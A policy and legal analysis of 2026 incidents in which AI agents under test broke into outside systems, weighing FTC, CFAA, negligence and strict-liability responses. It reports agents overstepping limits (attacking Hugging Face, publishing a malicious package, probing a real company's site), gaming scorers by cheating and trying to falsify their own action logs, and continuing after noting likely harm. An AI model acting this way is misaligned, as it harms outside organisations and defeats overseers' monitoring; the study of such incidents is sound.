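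Signs that the internet was real made no clear difference to whether Claude Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox. In one experiment, researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to settle on its plan to publish a malicious software package. When they added such signs, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement made a large difference. When the prompt said that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

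The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the items to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly included this judgement at about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently interpret the evidence when it lacked the history of the attack. When the researchers interrupted the run to ask about possible harm, the model sometimes conceded a small chance of it. When they then asked why it was continuing, it took the concession back in 56 per cent of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

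Another result complicates Anthropic's July suggestion about clearer prompts. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came last in the prompt, but in 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed it. The original run lasted 1,881 actions, so an instruction at the top would have been far back by the time it mattered. It might still have worked, since a model that reads the limit at the outset may never start down the wrong path, whereas the model in these replays was already well along it.

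The internal research model was more responsive to evidence. It spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was in a sealed replica, and it reached the same conclusion in three quarters of replays. It was also biased in reading the evidence, though less so, counting 31 per cent of the items as signs of a real system, against 66 per cent when separate copies each saw a single item. A real company's name had prompted it to stop, and when the researchers replaced that name with an invented one, it never stopped within the ten actions they replayed. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. When they gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty and replayed the run from the point where its target machine disappeared, it used the command within four turns every time.

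Opus 4.7 misjudged whether it had permission. When the researchers interrupted its attack with questions, it said in 89 per cent of answers that the company was real and in 75 per cent that it was authorised to be there. The model went on to act against the site in about two thirds of replays, whether or not they included a domain record showing a long-established business. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A firmer note in the operator's name cut it to zero. Without such prompting, the model's reasoning questioned its authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

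The July diagnosis fits some models better than others. A clearly marked boundary would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, and a way to give up would probably have stopped the research model, at least when its target first vanished. Both of these fixes are changes to the test. Mythos 5's behavior is much harder to explain this way, because the model continued after writing that the internet might be real.

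These results have limits. The replays start from a record in which the model is often already misbehaving, so it may partly be continuing a pattern. Not all of the automated classifications were checked by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited and unedited replays more than any single percentage, and the case against Mythos 5 rests mainly on such comparisons. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive. The study is also a company's examination of its own product, although in this case the company gave up an explanation that had suited it better.

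### Causes in training

Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause, but it disclosed a decision that probably made it worse. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, so it left them out of the other version, which it also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says removing the exercises was a mistake. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and a version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8.

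OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also looks for causes in training. It describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and lists four patterns behind them: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. During one training run that contributed to the unreleased research model, elaborate cheating became more common, and the training reinforced it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward.

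The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

OpenAI accepts much of the containment argument too. It monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but did not use that monitoring on these tests. It later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same security test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. A model's harness and instructions can evidently change its behavior a great deal, even when its training stays the same.

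### What outside reviewers found

Wijk and colleagues studied the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Many had written that the attack was outside their assigned task, and most went ahead anyway, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some agents refused to take part. Anthropic's July explanation does not fit agents that described their target as an outside company.

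Wijk and colleagues also found agents looking for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the sampled transcripts contained small, easily noticed trials of this. The usual aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues rarely saw agents try to deceive people. But reviewing logs is one of the ordinary practices that the containment view depends on, and it works less well if an agent can alter the logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

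This review can't show how much difference better containment would have made, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from omissions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They say their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Separately, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

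Anthropic's resampling results have had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October it published a separate assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but this was based only on Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, and it made no redactions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and, preferably with independent researchers, investigate what drove the behaviour in the worst cases and how training produced it.

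### Rules for test facilities or rules for models

If poor containment was the whole problem, regulators could concentrate on the places where developers test powerful models. They could require a check of every internet connection before a test, live monitoring, a written scope and a named person with the power to stop the run. They could also require a developer and its test company to agree in writing on whether a model will have internet access, which Anthropic and Irregular apparently failed to settle. An inspector could verify all of this without having to decide what a model believes. The rules would have to cover training as well, since that is when OpenAI's agents first built their message board. Regulators would also need to decide what happens when an evaluator provides internet access on purpose, as AISI did.

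If the models' behaviour was also at fault, rules for test facilities would address only part of the cause. Choosing between two versions of Mythos 5 was a product decision that no firewall would have changed. A regulator could require developers to test how a model behaves when its task is impossible or its scope is unclear, and to disclose the results along with any training decision that made them worse. Anthropic has already added similar tests to its pre-release checks. Setting a standard that a model must pass would be much harder, because Anthropic's earlier checks did not predict misbehaviour this severe, and the company says that building tests that reliably represent a model's behaviour in use remains an open research problem. For now, a duty to test and disclose looks easier to enforce than a duty to release only well-behaved models.

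The security technologist Bruce Schneier doubts that either approach will achieve much. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Foreign Policy, 2026), he calls the Hugging Face attack "a major security failure" but expects similar behaviour to recur, because people never specify a goal completely and a capable model can always satisfy it in some unwanted way. He considers controls on models futile when anyone can download a capable one from another country, and would rather give defenders the best AI available. This is a serious objection to rules meant to keep hacking ability away from criminals, but a weaker one to rules on how a few large developers train and test their own models, because the intrusions disclosed in 2026 came mostly from those developers' own training runs and tests.

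## The view that existing law and voluntary commitments are enough

Some officials and lawyers think the companies behind the intrusions are already legally responsible for them, so legislators need not write new rules for test facilities or models. They argue that an agent is software, and that a company built it, switched it on and gave it access. If it breaks into someone's computer, consumer protection law, computer crime law and ordinary civil suits apply as they would if the company had done the damage with any other tool. In their view, voluntary commitments can cover precautions that no law yet requires. How well this approach works depends mostly on whether a given law requires proof of intent.

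### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law against most kinds of business. He sees no need for new laws until product liability and consumer protection law have proved insufficient. Speaking about agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he said that when a person gives a tool an order and the tool carries it out, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, calls this the clearest statement on the subject from anyone in the administration. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" because he thinks it helps companies avoid blame for results they caused.

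Ferguson added that when AI companies had described a system as slipping out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. This claim doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had told its agents to solve test tasks, and many of them wrote that the attack was outside those tasks. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on the claim, because a company can be responsible for what its machine does unattended even if nobody ordered the particular act.

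The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Neither test requires intent to harm, so both suit the argument that an agent is a tool.

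The FTC has long applied the unfairness test to poor computer security. It sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers stole guests' card details, and in 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could bring such cases. A case against OpenAI could rest on similar failures: the login that many agents shared, the failure to monitor the security tests, and the decision to restart them on 7 July. Security tests benefit the public, but running them unmonitored adds little to that benefit.

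Injury to consumers would be harder to prove. The agents took one Hugging Face user's private file and circulated other users' login details, but OpenAI could argue that people whose details were already in a public dataset could have avoided the harm. Most of the harm fell on Hugging Face itself, which is a business and not clearly a consumer.

Ferguson has also read the unfairness test narrowly. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that the maker of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool to break the law. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. His dissent is consistent with his remarks in Austin, because no customer stood between OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. But when a customer's agent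 strays in ordinary use, the developer could cite Rytr in its defence.

A deception case needs a misleading claim. On the day of his Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay over its claims to consumers about what its AI could do. A summary on the legal site Mondaq describes false claims about AI products as the FTC's current focus. A developer's public statements about how safely it tests its models might count if consumers relied on them. Ferguson has also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. Google's case could test that idea because the company had known about Gemini's intrusions for weeks before the press asked, though the data belonged to other companies.

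The FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR, according to press reports that Zweifel-Keegan cites. The investigation reportedly covers the safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and the incidents outside sandboxes. Even if the FTC wins a case, it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. But it can place the company under an order, often for twenty years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Ferguson told Congress in April that the FTC should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

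### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against computer intrusion, makes unauthorised entry a crime and allows victims to sue. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) lists what a plaintiff must prove in the most common kind of civil claim. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and thereby obtained information. The computer must be "protected", which in practice includes almost any machine on the internet. The plaintiff must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

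Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the autumn that if the word "agent" were replaced by "employee", the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The substitution matters legally because courts can often hold a company criminally responsible for what an employee does on the job by attributing the employee's intentions to the company. A tool has no intentions in law, so Ferguson's argument makes it easier to say that OpenAI's software entered the servers but harder to say that OpenAI meant it to.

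### Access and Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important ruling so far on agents and the CFAA concerns the Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that Perplexity's agents were not allowed on the site. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

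Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The judge called the decision close. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the order.

Writing for the court, Smith began with the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" covers people and companies, but the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the court had to decide who had used it to access Amazon's computers. The court concluded that the user had, because the user's own browser exchanged data with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers never did so directly.

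Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the CFAA, its customers might have been guilty of helping it, and Smith doubted that Congress wanted to criminalise people who shop with an AI browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose description of the technology the court adopted, welcomed the ruling. It argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that make useful tools, which is a risk to consider if courts are asked to extend the act to agents.

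Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling decided only the temporary order, and the appeals court sent the case back to the district court.

The decision is deliberately narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of civil law that covers negligence and similar wrongs. He also left open whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to count as the one gaining entry. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had proved its losses.

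Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), expects that courts may treat an agent differently if it contacts a third party's servers without going through a user's device. The security tests were much closer to that situation. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, without instructions from any customer. If the agents were tools, OpenAI was their only user, and the Perplexity ruling gives it little help on the question of access.

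In ordinary use, the ruling moves responsibility away from the developer. In the earlier example, the architecture practice or its office manager would probably count as having accessed the hotel group's website. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns in its title that users might violate hacking law even though their agents can't. But the office manager didn't know the agent had found an old login, so a CFAA claim against the practice would probably fail for lack of intent.

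### Authorisation and knowledge

Courts have narrowed the meaning of unauthorised access in recent years, and Ropes & Gray summarise the two main decisions. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that automatically collecting public data is not access without authorisation. Whether access is unauthorised therefore depends heavily on whether a login or other technical barrier restricts it.

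Most of the serious intrusions would easily meet this part of the test. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and Gemini guessed a password. The German wikis and the State Department's visa form are different because both were open to anyone. Anthropic's models found services without a login, which are harder to classify because their owners had probably left them open by mistake.

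The main difficulty is proving knowledge. According to Johnson, the Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, when gaining entry, why the entry was not allowed. No employee asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own agents only after it had ended. They knew by early July that agents had taken control of the package store and reached the internet, but that was a leak in OpenAI's own sandbox. A prosecutor would need evidence that someone knew about the entry into another company's computers.

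Other parts of the CFAA don't remove the problem. One offence covers recklessly causing damage, but only when the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The act also bars civil suits under it for negligent software design, so a victim can't use it to sue over a carelessly built agent.

Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. Bailey was also unsure that amending it, as some bills propose, would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

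Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to have an agent-caused intrusion could say it didn't know what its agents might do. After several such incidents, he argues, the company responsible for the next one would be acting at least knowingly. He concedes that applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would be complicated, but thinks it would fit the spirit of the law.

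This argument has limited force in the cases already public because of their timing. Gemini's intrusions took place in May, and the attack on Hugging Face ended before any developer had announced an intrusion. AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, but AISI is a British government body. Kajunju's point will apply more directly to companies whose agents break into systems in 2027.

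Even then, it treats two kinds of knowledge as one. A company may know that its agents sometimes break into other systems without knowing that one is doing so now. Criminal law usually treats the first kind as recklessness if the company ignores a serious risk. Courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but only when someone believes that a fact is very probably true and takes steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that switched off its monitoring to avoid discovering intrusions might meet that standard, but one that carelessly failed to switch it on probably would not. On the facts disclosed so far, Bailey's reading of the CFAA is more convincing. Kajunju's argument is stronger in a negligence suit, where a plaintiff need only show that the company should have foreseen the harm.

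### Negligence and California's AB 316

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. The plaintiff does not have to show that anyone at the company intended the intrusion or knew about it.

The evidence that OpenAI was careless is substantial. The company had several warnings before the attack and still restarted its tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere. A jury could well conclude that a reasonable company would have acted differently.

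California also limits the defences available in claims over harm caused by AI. Under AB 316, a state law in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI did so autonomously. The law therefore covers both developers and operators of AI agents.

AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, and plaintiffs must still prove every part of an existing claim. Defendants can still dispute causation, blame somebody else or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The unforeseeability defence may rest on much the same facts as the claim that the AI acted by itself, but it gets weaker with each public incident, for the reason Kajunju gives.

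Another obstacle, which is not specific to AI, is that American courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses when the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged their property. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a leaking gas storage facility could not recover their lost income from the gas company. An organisation affected by an intrusion may have spent heavily on investigators and new credentials without any physical damage to its machines. It is uncertain whether courts would treat copied files or altered settings as property damage, and the answer may differ between states.

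Contract law avoids this problem, but only where there is a contract. Ropes & Gray note that website owners can still enforce their terms of service, and that hiQ, after winning its argument about the CFAA, later agreed to a $500,000 judgment for breaching LinkedIn's terms. A company that has no contract with the developer might claim trespass to chattels, a civil wrong that covers interference with movable property, but it would generally have to show that the interference was intentional and caused some actual harm.

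The facts of the case suggest several possible reasons why Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. OpenAI is a customer. The attack left Hugging Face's public models and datasets intact, so the provable loss may be small compared with the cost of suing one of the richest companies in the industry. A suit would also draw scrutiny to Hugging Face's own security, including the server flaw that exposed its credentials, and OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault. Hugging Face has time to decide, since the CFAA allows two years for a civil claim and California generally allows at least as long for negligence claims.

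Other affected organisations might not sue because they don't know that anything happened. Neither of the first two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed an intrusion. Even a victim with a strong negligence claim can't pursue it until somebody identifies the agent's owner, which is one reason some people want mandatory incident reports.

### The White House order and accord

President Donald Trump signed an executive order and a separate accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. The order is mainly about terminology and makes "super intelligence" the federal government's preferred name for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A definition could eventually affect which products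 a law covers, but it does not change who is liable for an intrusion.

In the accord, the companies addressed the intrusions directly by promising to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and form a board committee to study the results. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The article's list of signatories does not include any of the outside companies that run security tests.

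Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

The accord may have more legal effect than the phrase "morally binding" suggests. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments, presumably because a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived consumers. This would work best for promises that are easy to check, such as hiring an auditor. The promise about hacking is much weaker because it only commits companies to "work to ensure" a result, so a company that made a real effort and failed has arguably kept it.

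Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that incidents will have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said that only strong liability and regulation, along with changes to the race between developers, would reduce the risks. The intrusions partly support both critics. An auditor could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring or the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its test company, but the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and gives the public no right to see the findings, which AP says go to the board.

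### The argument from the American lead

The administration prefers voluntary steps mainly because of competition with China. In May Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier order on AI security because he disliked its text, and told reporters that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June set up voluntary cooperation between the government and the leading developers. It expressly ruled out using that part of the order to create mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to NOTUS. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that the order also told agencies to give priority to enforcing the law against AI-enabled cybercrime, which fits the view that existing law should be the main safeguard.

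On the day of the accord, Trump described AI as a race with only one winner and said, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, made a milder case. He said the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, and that innovation includes making models safer.

This argument is stronger against some rules than others. Requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing each model could cause long delays that competitors abroad would not face. Requiring them to check a sandbox's internet connection, or to monitor a security test while it runs, would take little time by comparison. The companies also slow down by choice. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing its progress sometimes meant not training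 a model at all.

Relying on existing law also has drawbacks for developers. They face an FTC investigation under a broad standard, an untested reading of the CFAA, and possible negligence suits in which a jury would decide afterward what reasonable care required. Developers might find it easier to follow a short, specific rule about containing and monitoring tests than to predict how existing law will be applied.

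## The view that developers and operators need a new liability

The Trump administration also wants AI developers to pay for the harm their products do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Bessent thinks existing law already makes them liable. Others who share his aim doubt that it does, and want Congress to create a new liability for developers, operators or both. Eastland reports that courts have few precedents on who owes damages when an agent goes wrong, or on how careful its developer has to be (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

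### The argument for a new liability

The argument starts from the fact that the harm falls on strangers. The company whose website Claude Opus 4.7 attacked was connected to the test only by having a name much like one that Irregular had invented. It had no contract in which to demand precautions or compensation, and it couldn't switch to a more careful developer. The developer benefits from the test while others bear part of the harm. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI in general, and argues that the risk should move from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues. Hugging Face is a partial exception, since OpenAI was its customer. In ordinary office use, an agent is also likely to stray into the systems of its operator's clients and suppliers, who usually have a contract with the operator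 but none with the developer.

The next premise is that current law depends on what a human intended. Computer crime law assumes that a person meant to break in, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, thinks Congress may need to act because agents are testing that assumption. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable. Weil is probably right about criminal law, but his claim is too strong for civil law, where a victim can sue for negligence without proving intent.

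A lawsuit in California may show how far existing law reaches. On 29 September the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group is seeking an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The injunction would mostly repeat existing law, but if OpenAI broke it, a court could hold the company in civil contempt without proof of intent. Another intrusion could therefore be expensive for OpenAI even if Congress passes no new law.

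The last premise is that the developer can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called such a party the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that the law should generally make that party pay. Only OpenAI could have monitored its security tests, and only Anthropic could have chosen the other version of Mythos 5. The affected organisations could have used better passwords, but every organisation on the internet would have to do so to match the protection one developer could provide by closing one connection.

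This premise is weaker in ordinary use. The operator decides which inbox and credentials an agent gets, and can easily narrow that access. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. If the developer and the operator can both prevent intrusions, a rule that always holds the developer liable gives the operator too little reason to be careful.

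### Negligence and strict liability

Unlike negligence, strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

If monitoring a series of tests costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $20 million intrusion from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, it reduces the expected harm by $1.6 million and is worth buying. A developer that skips it should lose a negligence case, provided the victim can find out that the monitoring was available and roughly what it would have done. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't need to know this. The developer has its own reason to compare the cost of monitoring with the expected harm, because it will pay for an intrusion whether or not it monitored the tests.

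Even with monitoring, there is still a 2 per cent chance of an intrusion, which makes the expected loss $400,000. Negligence law leaves that loss with the victim, while strict liability puts it on the developer, who may then run dangerous tests less often or look for a better precaution.

Strict liability suits AI partly because outsiders know little about how developers train and test models. The public knows about Anthropic's decision to leave out the exercises in accepting failure because Anthropic disclosed it. A plaintiff in a negligence case would have to find such decisions in a company's records and persuade a jury that they were unreasonable.

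A drawback of strict liability is that a careful company pays as much as a careless one for the same accident. The victim also still has to prove that the agent caused the loss and, in product liability, usually that the product was defective.

### The September hearing

These ideas came before a Senate homeland security subcommittee on 30 September. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, titled the hearing "Rogue AI". He listed recent attacks that affected the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hawley invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, who declined.

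Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm of Georgetown, the witness who compared OpenAI's reports to a confession, was fairly optimistic about civil law. He thought the Federal Trade Commission's powers and state tort law could both make developers answer for their agents, because judges can adapt old principles to new situations. He was less confident about criminal law, because lawmakers wrote its intent requirements for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

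LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would apply strict liability to developers and deployers only when an AI-related cyber incident leads to serious physical injury or death. None of the intrusions disclosed in 2026 is known to have physically hurt anyone, so this rule would not have applied to them. For other losses, Ohm suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack. Victims can already sue under the act, but they must prove intentional access. The new right would help them only if it dropped that requirement for agents.

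Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, described how an AI model guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility, with more than 2,800 attempts to use credentials. Existing law can handle such a case because a human intended to break in, so Ohm's proposals matter for intrusions that nobody intended.

Hawley described his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", which fairly summarizes strict liability but not the bill he was about to announce. He came closer to the bill when he said the makers should be responsible if they build an agent "in a reckless kind of way" and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank.

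Most Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to the president's position. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the danger of falling behind China. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. Several witnesses were more interested in what developers must do to prevent harm than in who pays for it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted the law to give independent researchers the same access that employees have while a model is in development.

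### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced their bill on 1 October, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the CFAA and create criminal and civil liability, with different tests for operators and developers.

For operators, the main condition is recklessness. Roll Call describes liability for "reckless deployment". *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives a more detailed account, adding that the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. An operator who gives an agent every password in the company and ignores repeated warnings may well be reckless without knowing that the agent will break into anything. If the bill also requires knowledge, it would cover few operators beyond those who expect an intrusion and proceed anyway.

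The standard for holding developers liable would be lower. According to 葉, a developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is unusually low for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

The large developers would find it hard to deny that they knew, because they run tests such as ExploitGym to measure how well their models can hack. One objection is that the bill would punish safety testing, since a developer that runs such tests produces evidence against itself. But a developer that avoids testing a powerful model would still face the argument that it should have known. Unlike a rule based only on actual knowledge, the bill removes much of the benefit of staying ignorant.

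The word "reasonable" poses the harder problem for testing. Evaluators switch off cyber classifiers on purpose, and a prosecutor might call that a missing safeguard. Unless a sealed test environment with live monitoring counts as a reasonable safeguard, developers may run fewer or weaker tests. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that protects properly contained tests.

Under the bill, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences. Affected organisations could presumably sue too, because the bill provides for civil liability and the CFAA already lets victims bring civil claims. State prosecutors could act even if the federal government preferred not to prosecute a developer.

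### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). According to Stanciuc, the draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A claimant would therefore have to prove the harm and its cause, but not that the developer was careless.

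The draft follows most directly from the argument about strangers. An affected organisation usually can't see how a developer trained or tested its model, and under the draft the organisation wouldn't need to find out.

Strict liability could also discourage developers from finding and disclosing intrusions by their agents. The first two companies that Anthropic reached learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic had searched its own records. Under strict liability, such a search may only expose a developer to claims it might never have faced otherwise. A larger penalty for concealment, or reduced damages for companies that report promptly, could change that incentive. On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Eastland notes that it did not specify the consequences. Strict liability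 probably needs to be paired with a firm duty to report.

Insurance is another difficulty. Companies usually insure against strict liability, but insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and few victims of these intrusions have published theirs. Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times, whereas a single flaw in a popular model could produce claims against thousands of customers in the same week. OpenAI or Google could pay most claims out of its own funds, but a startup that builds an agent on someone else's model might find cover expensive or unavailable.

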